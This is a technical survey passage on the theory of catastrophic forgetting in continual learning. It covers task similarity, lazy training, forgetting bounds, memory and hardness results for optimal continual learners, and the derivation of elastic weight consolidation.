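Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three standard image classifiers (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output head for each task. They repeated the main tests on CIFAR-100 with a single head. The network had to identify the broader group an image belonged to, such as trees or vehicles, and the second task changed the classes within those groups, for example from bicycles to motorcycles.

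In both experiments, most of the damage was in the layers nearest the output. The early layers responded similarly to first-task images before and after the second task, and freezing the earliest ones during that task hardly affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting early layers helped far less. Elastic weight consolidation and replay both worked mainly by reducing changes in the later layers.

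Ramasesh and colleagues then tested how much usable information about the first task survived training on the second. They fed first-task images to the CIFAR-10 networks after that training, recorded the activity at every stage, and fitted a new linear classifier to it. The table gives first-task accuracy in percent.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
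| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| After it, with a new linear readout | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Untrained network with a linear readout | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The new readout recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in DenseNet, 93% in ResNet and 96% in VGG. The untrained networks did much worse, so the large number of activations alone does not explain the recovery. The new readout also relied less on the final layers than one fitted before the second task.

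Fitting the readout requires labelled images from the first task, which a continual learner may no longer have. The readout could also use early layers that weren't directly connected to the original output head. The experiment therefore shows that the network still contained the information but could no longer use it to answer. A ResNet also relearned the first task quickly, soon overtaking a network trained on that task alone for the same total number of passes.

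### Why similar tasks seemed both better and worse

Ramasesh and colleagues also found that similarity between tasks had puzzling effects on forgetting. When the first task was to distinguish two objects, such as a ship and a truck, learning a second pair of objects caused less forgetting than learning a pair of animals. But when the first task had four classes, two animals and two objects, learning two new objects caused more forgetting of the old objects than of the old animals.

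Their explanation is that similarity depends on the network's features, and so on its earlier training. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently. It represents all the tasks similarly, and training on the slightly less similar one causes more forgetting. A network that has learned to tell animals from objects represents them differently, so training on one causes little forgetting of the other.

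To vary similarity continuously, they blended the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first. Forgetting was worst at an intermediate blend. They explained this with a model in which the features are frozen after the first task and only the last layer keeps learning. In this model, a gradient step on a new example changes the output for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their features times the slope of the new example's loss with respect to the output. Forgetting is therefore small when the tasks are very different, because their features barely overlap, and when they are nearly identical, because there is little left to learn.

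With one example per task and a linear model, this reasoning gives a simple formula. Let both inputs have length 1 and meet at an angle θ, and let r be the model's error on the new example just before it trains on that example. Fitting the new example changes the prediction on the old one by r cos θ, so if the model had fitted the old example exactly,

forgetting = r² cos²θ.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, came to a different conclusion, that forgetting increases as tasks become more alike. They assumed fixed features and measured similarity by the principal angles between the two tasks' data, as those features represent it. Their exact expression for forgetting includes both the overlap and the error that remains on the new task. Their conclusion rests on the overlap factor, which is easier to see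 in the simpler bound they derived. For a single later task, it is

forgetting ≤ σ² cos²θ₁ ‖c‖²,

where σ measures the spread of the old data along its main direction, θ₁ is the smallest principal angle, and c is the correction that the new task requires. If c stays the same, the bound rises as the tasks align.

But c usually changes with the angle. If one rule of limited size generates the labels of both tasks, a model that has learned the first task already nearly solves a closely aligned second one. In the one-example case, r is then proportional to sin θ, and forgetting is proportional to sin²θ cos²θ. Forgetting therefore peaks at 45°, as in the exact two-task formula for a single pass.

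Doan and colleagues' conclusion holds when similar inputs have conflicting labels. Suppose the first input is (1, 0) with answer 1, and the second lies 1° away with answer 0. After the model fits the second example, its prediction on the first drops from 1 to 0.0003, which is almost total forgetting. The tasks are still jointly realizable, but only with a weight of about −57 on the second coordinate. Evron and colleagues measure forgetting relative to the squared size of the joint solution, which makes the same loss about 0.0003. The same pair of tasks can therefore rank very differently under the two analyses.

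The bound is also loose when tasks have several examples. Evron and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it can be positive even when there is no forgetting. Suppose the first task has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the second has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every answer is 1. To learn the second task, the model only has to change its third weight, which the first task doesn't use, so it forgets nothing. The bound is still 1, because it multiplies the perfect overlap on the shared input by the size of a correction that is perpendicular to that input.

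### Similar features and similar readouts

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) analysed a small network whose features change during training. In a teacher-student model, one network (the teacher) generates the labels and another (the student) learns to reproduce them. Using a different teacher for each task lets researchers control task similarity exactly. In the main analysis, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to reproduce both teachers. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights. The student had a separate output head for each task and saw a fresh random input at every step, so it could not overfit.

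When the number of inputs is very large, a few overlaps between the weights of the student and the teachers determine the error. Lee and colleagues derived equations for how these overlaps evolve, and the results closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs. The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the teachers are perpendicular, each of the student's hidden units can specialise in one of them, and that correlated teachers are harder to separate.

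The effect of similarity also depended on when it was measured. When the teachers had identical input weights, the student forgot quickly just after the switch, but then recovered much of the performance it had lost on the first task. An experimenter who stopped early could have concluded that identical features are especially harmful. Similarity helped students learn the second task at first, but students moving between similar tasks later got stuck at an error level that a freshly initialised student would have got past.

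Tasks can also be similar in their features or in their readouts, Lee and colleagues' term for how the output layer combines features. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout. In simulations with wider networks, peak forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts were identical. At the end of training, forgetting was lowest when both were identical. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction in a linear teacher-student model, where the two kinds of similarity also affect transfer and retention differently.

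The table shows how far the definitions differ.

| Work | Tasks are similar when | Forgetting is | Most forgetting at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | their data meet at small angles, given fixed features | the squared change in old predictions | high similarity |
| Evron and colleagues | their inputs meet at small angles | the loss on old tasks, with the joint solution scaled to size 1 or less | intermediate similarity, on the first pass |
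| Ramasesh and colleagues | the new data contain a large share of the old | the drop in old accuracy | intermediate similarity |
| Lee and colleagues | their teachers' input weights point the same way | the rise in expected error | intermediate similarity, in most cases |

Doan and colleagues' measure also counts a change as forgetting when it improves a prediction on the old task. This makes no difference if the model had fitted the old task perfectly, but otherwise it can.

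### Similarity and spare capacity

Even under a single definition of similarity, the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on how overparameterized the model is. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) showed this for linear regression on two tasks in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*. The first task is arbitrary, and the second keeps the first task's labels but randomly rotates its inputs within some of the dimensions, much as Permuted MNIST scrambles pixels. The tasks become less similar as the share of rotated dimensions grows.

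They derived an exact formula for the expected forgetting on the worst possible first task. The table gives its values for a model with very many weights. Each row corresponds to a number of independent directions in the first task's data, given as a percentage of the number of weights. This percentage decreases from top to bottom, so spare capacity increases. On this scale, a model that always answers 0 has a loss of 1.

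| Data directions, as a share of weights | 25% rotated | 50% rotated | 75% rotated | 100% rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 2.000 |
| 50% | 0.097 | 0.273 | 0.535 | 0.875 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting only in the bottom row, where the model has plenty of spare weights. There, two very different tasks use nearly perpendicular directions and hardly interfere. In the top row, the second task determines every weight, so the model has to overwrite its old solution, and forgetting grows steadily with the difference between the tasks.

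But extra capacity does not always help. With half the dimensions rotated, forgetting is about 0.061 in both of the last two rows, and it tends to 0.0625 as the spare capacity grows. In that limit, forgetting is α²(1 − α)² when a share α of the dimensions is rotated. This is again the squared error on the new task multiplied by the squared overlap, since the old solution gets the new answers wrong by a fraction α and the inputs overlap by 1 − α. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same interaction between similarity and capacity in neural networks trained on permuted images.

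### Lazy training and the effect of width

Under some conditions, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden units and divides by √m, a common scaling in theory. If every unit changes in the helpful direction, each has to change by only about 1/√m to move the total by 1. With 10,000 units that is 0.01. The weights w then stay close to their starting values w₀, and the network's output f is approximately

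f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

This expression is linear in the weights, and the starting gradients ∇f(x; w₀) act as fixed features. Theorists call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. The table of overlaps between these features is the neural tangent kernel, the NTK in Doan and colleagues' title. In feature learning, which Lee and colleagues studied, the weights move far enough to change the features, so the linear theorems no longer apply. Ramasesh and colleagues' frozen-feature model lies in between, because the first task shapes the features before they freeze.

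If wide networks are lazier, they might also forget less. The evidence conflicted for several years, as Taheri and colleagues describe in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*. Mirzadeh and others reported in 2022 that greater width always reduced forgetting. Wenger and others found in 2023 that the benefit disappears if training continues to convergence. Earlier results from Ramasesh and colleagues fit the second finding. They trained networks to fit the training data perfectly. Over a roughly tenfold range of network sizes, the wider networks were more accurate on each task but lost about the same percentage of their first-task accuracy.

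*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) could reconcile these results. According to Taheri and colleagues' summary, it attributes the benefit of width to the kernel regime, where training stops before the weights have moved far. On this account, a wide network that trains long enough to change its features loses the advantage. But a lazy network, which keeps its initial features, cannot develop better ones for a task that needs them.

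*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics. Order parameters are a few summary quantities that determine how a very large system behaves, like the weight overlaps in Lee and colleagues' equations. A phase transition is an abrupt change in that behaviour. Schliserman and colleagues point out that such analyses, including Graldi and colleagues', usually require shallow networks or infinite width. In these settings, depth affects forgetting mainly through fixed properties of the features or through changes in the last layer. The analyses therefore reveal little about deep networks of ordinary width whose layers all keep changing.

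Another theoretical account tracks how features change, but in a small network. *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) finds that gradient descent favours features with strong signals even when weaker ones are more robust. Features that were useful for an earlier task may be unrelated to the labels of a later one, and the network discards them as it adapts.

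### A forgetting bound for a two-layer network

Taheri and colleagues proved what they describe as the first closed-form bounds on forgetting for neural networks trained by gradient descent. Each of their tasks is a noisy version of the XOR problem. One class forms two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, and the other forms two more along a perpendicular direction. No straight line can separate the classes, but a network whose hidden units square their inputs can, because squaring removes the sign that distinguishes opposite clusters. The cluster directions of different tasks are also perpendicular to one another.

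Let d be the number of input dimensions, n the number of examples per task, m the number of hidden units, and s the step size multiplied by the number of steps per task. After K tasks, the rise in training loss on task k is at most of order

s√(K − k)/(d√n) + s√(K − k)/(d² polylog d) + s²K²/√m,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where polylog d is a power of log d. The first term comes from having a finite sample, the second from noise in the inputs, and the third from the network's departure from the linear approximation.

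According to the first term, more data for later tasks should protect earlier ones. In the linear approximation, training on a later task raises the output along the directions in which its positive examples vary and lowers it along those in which its negative examples vary. The noise is the same in both classes, so with unlimited data its effects cancel, leaving only the later task's own cluster directions, which are perpendicular to the old ones. With a finite sample, the cancellation is incomplete, and the remaining interference shrinks as 1/√n.

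In the experiments, too, larger samples for later tasks reduced forgetting of the first task when the first task's sample was held fixed. This held for several loss functions and types of hidden unit. It was also generally true when the network learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 from 50 images, and then 2 and 3 from varying numbers of images.

In Cao and colleagues' earlier experiments, by contrast, less data per task went with better backward transfer. The two results are compatible because the learner in Cao and colleagues' analysis passes over the data once, so more examples also mean more gradient steps. Taheri and colleagues held the number of steps fixed when they varied the amount of data. When they doubled the steps from 2,000 to 4,000 per task over six tasks, the network forgot more of the first task.

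Taken literally, the theorem's conditions are far from practical. The theorem requires about d²K examples per task and d⁸K⁴ hidden units to make forgetting vanish as d grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, three tasks (K = 3) with ten input dimensions (d = 10) would need 300 examples per task and 8 billion units. Three tasks on 784-pixel images, as in MNIST, would need about 10²⁵ units. Even then, the bound shrinks only as a power of 1/log d. The width needed in practice is probably much smaller. In an experiment with three tasks, increasing the width from 100 units helped, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference.

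The other assumptions are restrictive too. Training has to stop early enough for the network to remain lazy, the output weights stay fixed, and the number of tasks can grow only very slowly with the input dimension. Perpendicular clusters are also a favorable case, like the 90° angle in linear regression. Taheri and colleagues give a more general expression in which overlap between tasks adds interference, but the simpler bound requires that tasks not overlap. They leave feature learning as an open problem.

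### Deep networks and nonconvex sets

Schliserman and colleagues' theorems of June 2026 cover homogeneous networks and do not assume lazy training or infinite width. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by cʳ for some fixed r. A network of r layers has this property if it has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and its hidden units use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

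As with linear classifiers, training with a vanishingly small penalty on weight changes is equivalent, apart from the scale of the weights, to repeatedly projecting the weights onto the tasks' margin sets. But unlike with linear classifiers, these sets can be nonconvex, so a straight line between two points in a set may leave the set. The weights may then have several nearest points in a set, and moving to one of them can take the model further from the weights that solve all the tasks.

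A model with four weights shows what can go wrong. For an input (x₁, x₂), it computes

f = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

Each of two tasks has one positive example, (1/9, 1) for the first and (1/9, −1) for the second. The model solves a task when its score f on that example is at least 1. Setting u₁ = 3 and the other weights to 0 gives a score of exactly 1 on both. (The theorem uses slightly perturbed versions of these inputs, which shows that the failure does not depend on exact values.)

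Starting from zero, the model can solve the first task by raising u₁ to 3 or by raising u₂ to 1. The second solution is closer, so the projection moves there. The score on the second task is now −1. Fixing that with u₁ would require a move of at least 3, but adjusting u₂ and v₂ requires a move of about 1.2. Each later projection also moves to the closer solution.

| Stage | u₁ | u₂ | v₂ | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
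|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.12 | −1 | 1 |
| Task 1 again | 0 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1 | −1 |
| Task 2 again | 0 | 0.84 | 1.30 | −1 | 1 |

The weight v₁ also stays at zero. However often the two tasks alternate, the model misclassifies the one it did not just train on. Schliserman and colleagues prove that, for their perturbed version, the weights always stay a distance of at least 2 from every joint solution, and the score on the worse task falls short by at least 1.5. Forgetting is therefore catastrophic in the strict sense with only two tasks, in any order.

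The same tasks would cause no lasting forgetting in an ordinary linear classifier. Since u₁² − v₁² and u₂² − v₂² can each take any value, the four-weight model can represent the same predictions as a linear model with two weights. If one projects those two weights directly, the shortfall on the other task falls from 1.98 after the first fit to 0.17 after the hundredth and continues towards zero. The failure therefore comes entirely from how the four weights encode the prediction. It does not require starting from zero, because one can adjust the inputs to produce a similar failure for random starting weights within any bounded region.

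### How close is close enough?

Schliserman and colleagues also proved that if the model starts close enough to a joint solution, its distance from the set of joint solutions shrinks geometrically when tasks arrive in a cyclic order. The same holds in expectation when they arrive in random order. They have in mind large pretrained models, which often do fairly well on a new task before any further training and so may already be near a joint solution.

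For ten tasks and a network with two or more layers, the theorem applies only if training starts within 0.6% of the solution, relative to the length of the solution's weight vector. At best, its bound on the distance to the solution falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 40 fits in random order, and every 400 in cyclic order. A linear model has no such limit on its starting point, because its output has no curvature in the weights. Low error on each new task does not show that a large network's weights are within the required distance of a joint solution.

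The convergence theorem also requires the network's output and its slope to change at limited rates as the weights move. Ordinary ReLU networks do not meet the slope condition because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, but smoother variants can meet both conditions within a bounded region of weights. The projection result assumes that training finds the best possible weights for each penalised task, but gradient descent on a deep network may stop at worse ones. The assumption that the tasks have a joint solution is milder here than in the linear theory, because large networks are more flexible.

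The guaranteed rate depends on depth through r/G, where G limits how steeply the output can change with the weights. Each extra layer adds 1 to r, while G typically grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee tends to weaken as networks get deeper. Schliserman and colleagues connect this to 2024 experiments by Guha and Lakshman in which deeper networks forgot more. A weaker upper bound is consistent with that finding but does not prove it, because the bound may just become looser with depth.

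## How much memory and computation an algorithm needs to avoid forgetting

The guarantees so far apply to particular learners, mostly ones that train by gradient descent and store only their weights. Other theorems, which no benchmark could supply, describe what any algorithm would need to avoid forgetting, regardless of what it stores or how it trains.

### Staying in the overlap

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, define a continual learner very broadly, as one that passes its weights and any other stored information from one task to the next. This information could be saved examples, the importance scores of elastic weight consolidation, or a model that generates old data. Each task has a set of acceptable weight settings, which are those that meet a chosen criterion, such as an average loss of at most 0.01. After every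 task, an optimal learner's weights must be acceptable for all the tasks so far.

Suppose a model has two weights, so that each setting of them is a point on a plane. The acceptable settings for the first task fill a circle, and those for the second fill another circle that partly overlaps it. After both tasks, the weights must lie in the lens-shaped overlap. If the only acceptable settings for a third task are two small dots, one inside the lens and one just outside it, the learner has to move to the dot inside. But if it has stored only its current position, it can't tell which dot that is, because the same position could lie in many different lenses.

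Suppose 100 settings matter, and earlier tasks may have ruled out any combination of them. If the next task accepts only one setting, the learner must adopt it or, if an earlier task ruled it out, report a conflict. Any of the 100 could be that setting, so the learner must store whether each one has been ruled out, which takes 100 bits.

Guaranteeing that some setting solves every task barely reduces the memory a learner needs. Suppose two task histories each leave 50 of 100 settings open, but not the same 50. Each history then leaves open at least one setting that the other rules out. If the next task accepts only one such setting from each history, the correct choice depends on which history occurred, so the learner's memory state must differ between them. There are about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50 open settings, and distinguishing them all takes 97 bits.

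Knoblauch and colleagues call the general requirement perfect memory. The learner must be able to reconstruct every setting of the weights that earlier tasks have not ruled out, except that when several settings perform identically on every possible task, one of them is enough. Read literally, their definition of optimality also requires success on conflicting tasks that no weights can solve. The proof makes sense if the learner may report a conflict instead.

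A learner can remember earlier tasks perfectly without keeping their data. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) studies a learner that stores the set of all weights that solve every task so far, and searches only within that set when a new task arrives. In linear regression this set is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, so the learner can describe it by its current weights and the directions that earlier tasks have fixed. With d weights there are at most d such directions, however many tasks arrive.

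In the two-weight model introduced earlier, the first task fixes w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free. A learner that records this constraint can fit the second task by changing only w₂, so it reaches the joint solution (1, −1) immediately, without forgetting the first task. But the size of the record grows with the square of the number of weights. It may need a million numbers for a model with a thousand weights, and a trillion for a model with a million.

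### When the overlap is hard to find

Even a learner with a complete record has to find a point in the overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is NP-hard in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

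The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a row of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied when at least one of the three is in its named position.

3-SAT can be encoded as a sequence of learning tasks for a small model. The model takes numbers pᵢ and qᵢ as inputs and predicts the sum of pᵢwᵢ² + qᵢwᵢ over all its weights wᵢ. A task with p₁ = 1, all other inputs 0 and correct answer 1 forces w₁ to be either 1 (on) or −1 (off). One such task for each weight makes every weight a switch. The rule "switch 1 on, switch 2 on or switch 3 off" becomes a task that requires w₁ + w₂ − w₃ to be at least −1. The sum is −3 if all three switches are in the wrong position and at least −1 otherwise. Any learner that could always find acceptable weights for such tasks could therefore solve 3-SAT.

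Knoblauch and colleagues rely on a result in Theobald's *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* that uses a similar two-stage construction. The result concerns tropical hypersurfaces, which are shapes made of flat pieces where at least two of several linear functions tie for the lowest value. Deciding whether many of them share a point is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and itself in NP, but a fast algorithm exists when the number of hypersurfaces is fixed. So if each task contributes one hypersurface, the problem becomes hard only as the number of tasks grows.

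Knoblauch and colleagues also wrongly claim that the problem is hard for linear models whose error on each example must stay below a limit. Each example gives two linear inequalities, so a task's acceptable settings form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Linear programming on the combined inequalities can quickly find a setting acceptable to all tasks, if one exists. The paper they cite for polytopes, *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (Tiwary, 2008), proves that a different problem is NP-complete: deciding whether the intersection of two polytopes differs from a third, when at least one of the first two is given by its corners. Deciding whether two polytopes intersect at all is easy, whether they are given by corners or by inequalities.

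Peng and colleagues repeat the claim about polytopes and add that assuming a joint solution exists avoids the NP-hardness. The assumption removes the need to check that a solution exists, but finding one can still be hard. If a fast algorithm found a solution whenever there was one, we could determine whether any given 3-SAT problem has a solution by running the algorithm for its guaranteed time and checking the result. Jointly realizable linear regression is easy because its solution sets are flat.

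Joint training is also NP-hard in the worst case, because a model with access to all the data must still find a point in the same overlap. In practice, gradient descent often fits large networks to all their training data anyway. The computational theorem is therefore weak evidence about why networks forget, whereas the memory requirement does distinguish continual learning from joint training.

### What NP-hardness means after October 2026

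The P versus NP question, which is still open, asks whether any NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. If P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Researchers often went further and assumed that such problems need exponential time. That assumption rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate conjecture that the time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches.

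An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news that week in *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n switches. The divisor √log n rises only from about 2.6 at a thousand switches to 3.7 at a million, so the running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n.

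NP-hardness alone therefore no longer supports the claim that optimal continual learning takes exponential time. But the refutation does not supply a faster continual learner. The constructions above turn 3-SAT into a learning problem, and a faster method for 3-SAT helps with learning only if learning problems can also be translated efficiently into 3-SAT. The memory theorems do not depend on any of these conjectures.

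### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) worked out how the memory needed to learn classifiers with two labels grows as tasks accumulate, which Knoblauch and colleagues had not done. Their learner may draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next. After the last task, its error must be at most ε on every task. The tasks are jointly realizable, meaning that a single rule from a known class labels all of them correctly.

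The bound depends on the number of tasks k, the number of bits b in one example, and the VC dimension d of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. Chen and colleagues proved that for some classes, any learner that sees each task once needs on the order of

kdb/ε bits.

Storing one rule from the class takes only about db bits. With 100 tasks and an error limit of 1%, the learner needs about 10,000 times as much memory as the correct rule takes up, ignoring constants.

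A simplified version of the proof shows why the learner needs so much memory. Items come in k blocks. Each of the first k tasks contains d items from its own block, all labelled 1, so a learner could solve them all by labelling everything 1. The final task contains other items from just one of the blocks, all labelled 0, and there are too many of them to memorise. To do well on every task, the learner must therefore remember enough about the d old items in that block to distinguish them from the rest. It could not have known which block the final task would use, so it must have kept details of the old items in every block.

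Storing examples comes close to this limit. Up to logarithmic factors, d/ε examples per task are enough to reach the required accuracy, and storing them for k tasks takes about kdb/ε bits. For the worst classes, no other summary can use much less memory. Chen and colleagues point out that Knoblauch and colleagues' argument gives a bound of only order db, which does not grow with the number of tasks.

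### Several passes and a majority vote

A learner needs much less memory if it can go through the whole sequence several times. In each pass, Chen and colleagues' algorithm fits a new rule to a small sample, giving more weight to examples that its earlier rules got wrong. It then classifies by a majority vote of all its rules. It has to store the rules and a working sample, but not a separate collection of examples for every task.

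The vote is usually not a rule in the class, so the algorithm is improper, meaning that it may output any function. A proper learner must output a rule from the class. The single-pass bound applies to both kinds of learner. With c passes, the improper algorithm needs about ((k/ε)^(2/c) + c) · db bits when d is large, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For some classes, a proper learner with c passes needs at least about (k/(c³ε)) · db bits.

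The table applies these formulas to 10,000 tasks and an error limit of 1%. Memory is in multiples of db, without constants or logarithms.

| Passes | Enough for the improper algorithm | Least for any proper learner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,004 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 26 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24 | 125 |

With a single pass, either kind of learner needs about a million. Chen and colleagues regard neural networks as improper learners, so the more favorable column applies to them. But the algorithm draws fresh examples from every task on every pass. A car that keeps returning to the same countries could do that, but a learner that never returns to old tasks would have to store their data, which brings back the original memory requirement.

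### Shared features with frozen readouts

Tasks can also share structure without sharing a single solution. Peng and Risteski (2022), in *Continual learning*, study a model with a fixed number of features and a separate readout for each task. The model is told which task it is working on. Training may keep adjusting the features, but each readout stays frozen once its task is over, because the data for retuning it may be gone. Throughout training on a new task, the error on every old task must stay small.

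Their algorithm DPGrad achieves this when the features are linear functions of the input. Suppose the first task's answer is x₁, and the model learns x₁ as its first feature, with a readout that selects that feature. The second task's answer is x₁ + x₂. Ordinary gradient descent might change the first feature to include x₂, which would make its predictions for the first task wrong. DPGrad changes the features only in ways that leave the old readouts' outputs the same, and only along input directions that the existing features do not cover. In this example, it can only add x₂ as a second feature, which the new readout adds to the first.

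Sharing features also saves memory. With 10,000 input dimensions, 1,000 tasks and 20 features, separate linear models would need 10 million weights, while the shared model needs 220,000. The guarantee assumes that the inputs have mean zero and vary equally in all directions, and that each new task either fits the existing features exactly or needs a clearly new one. Peng and Risteski say that the algorithm could be adapted to inputs that vary unequally but would then need more data.

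For nonlinear features, they proved that no such algorithm exists in general, even with unlimited computing time. For some feature classes that a two-layer convolutional network can represent, no proper learner can guarantee an error below 1/1000 on all tasks with probability at least one half.

The learner has to commit to a readout before it knows which features the next task will need. Suppose only two feature maps are available, one that computes the features (f, g) and one that computes (h, f). The first task's answer is f, so the learner must freeze a readout that selects either the first feature or the second. If the next task needs g, the learner has to use the first map, and if it needs h, the second. A learner that froze the wrong readout must fail on one of the tasks.

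Saved examples would not help while the readout is frozen, but retraining the readout on them would remove this obstacle. A richer feature class that included the map (f, h) would also remove it. Linear features do not face the obstacle because their class contains every such rearrangement. The theorem therefore rules out sharing features with frozen readouts and a restricted feature class, but not other ways of sharing them.

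### How a learner without stored data can still succeed

A linear learner that stores only its weights can make its expected forgetting approach zero when jointly realizable tasks arrive in random order. This does not contradict the impossibility results, which concern a much stricter requirement.

Suppose a learner passes a task in the two-weight model if its squared error on that task is at most 0.01. Plain sequential training, alternating between the two tasks, first passes both after the eighth fit, while the learner that recorded the first task's solution line passes both after two. From the second fit to the seventh, plain sequential training always fails one of the tasks, so it is not optimal in Knoblauch and colleagues' sense even though its forgetting tends to zero.

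The other difference is that Chen and colleagues require a small error on every task, whereas the random-order theorems bound the average error across tasks. In the simplified version of Chen and colleagues' proof, a learner with very little memory could label everything in the final task's block 0 and everything else 1. It would be right on every task except the earlier one that used the same block. With 1,000 tasks in all, its average error would be 0.1%, yet it would have forgotten that one task completely.

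Joint realizability alone therefore doesn't explain the favorable results, because Chen and colleagues' hard tasks are also jointly realizable. In the linear theory, random order helps because recently fitted tasks are a representative sample of all the tasks, so weights that suit the next task tend to suit the old ones. In an arbitrary order, recent tasks may not be representative, and the memoryless linear learner can forget almost everything. The learner that stores the full solution set forgets nothing, regardless of order.

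### Do the theorems explain why replay works?

Knoblauch and colleagues say their results explain why replay has beaten regularization in experiments. They argue that replay approximates the data of all past tasks, so training on it leads to weights near the true overlap, the region where weights are acceptable for every task. A regularization method assumes a particular shape for the region of acceptable weights, and that assumption is usually wrong.

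This is a reasonable account of the geometry, but it does not follow from the perfect-memory theorem, which covers only learners that never fail. Real replay methods store far too little to qualify. In Farquhar and Gal's experiments, storing forty examples per task was enough to help greatly, which the theorem does not predict. The theorem does not rank imperfect memories. It also gives no reason to prefer stored examples over other records, since in linear regression a list of fixed directions is enough.

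The theorem also cannot explain why elastic weight consolidation did well on task-incremental Split MNIST but failed on the class-incremental version. Knoblauch and colleagues note that their results carry over to models that know which task they face, so the same requirement applies in both settings.

Chen and colleagues' bound supports replay more directly, because it shows that storing examples uses close to the least memory possible in the worst case. But it also implies that any memory of fixed size, whatever it stores, must eventually fail on some sequences of tasks. Replay buffers in practice are often fixed in size, so their success depends on real task sequences being easier than the worst case.

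## What regularization methods can guarantee

Regularization methods keep no old examples and instead penalize changes to the weights. The guarantees theorists can prove for them depend mainly on how closely this penalty matches the loss on the old tasks.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived elastic weight consolidation from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network learns task A and then task B. In Bayesian terms, training looks for the weights θ that are most probable given the data, and Bayes' rule gives

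log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B. The second contains everything that task A's data imply about the weights. With the exact second term, a learner could discard task A's data and still find the same weights as joint training. For a neural network the term is too complicated to compute, so the method approximates it.

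Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the approximation step by step. Let θ_A be the weights after task A. They minimise −log p(θ | A), so its slope there is zero, and a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only the curvature:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is roughly the number of examples times the Fisher information matrix F, which needs only first derivatives. But F has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large network. Elastic weight consolidation therefore keeps only the diagonal entries Fᵢ, one per weight, and replaces the number of examples with an adjustable strength λ. Training on task B then minimises

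L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)².

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffness λFᵢ. The derivation justifies this form but does not bound how much the network forgets. The Taylor expansion is accurate only near θ_A, and the diagonal approximation omits interactions between weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' evidence was experimental. On ten Atari games, an agent trained by plain gradient descent never learned more than one, while an agent with the penalty learned several. The agents also had a short-term replay buffer and a few reserved weights for each game, so the penalty was not the only thing protecting old skills.

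### What the diagonal leaves out

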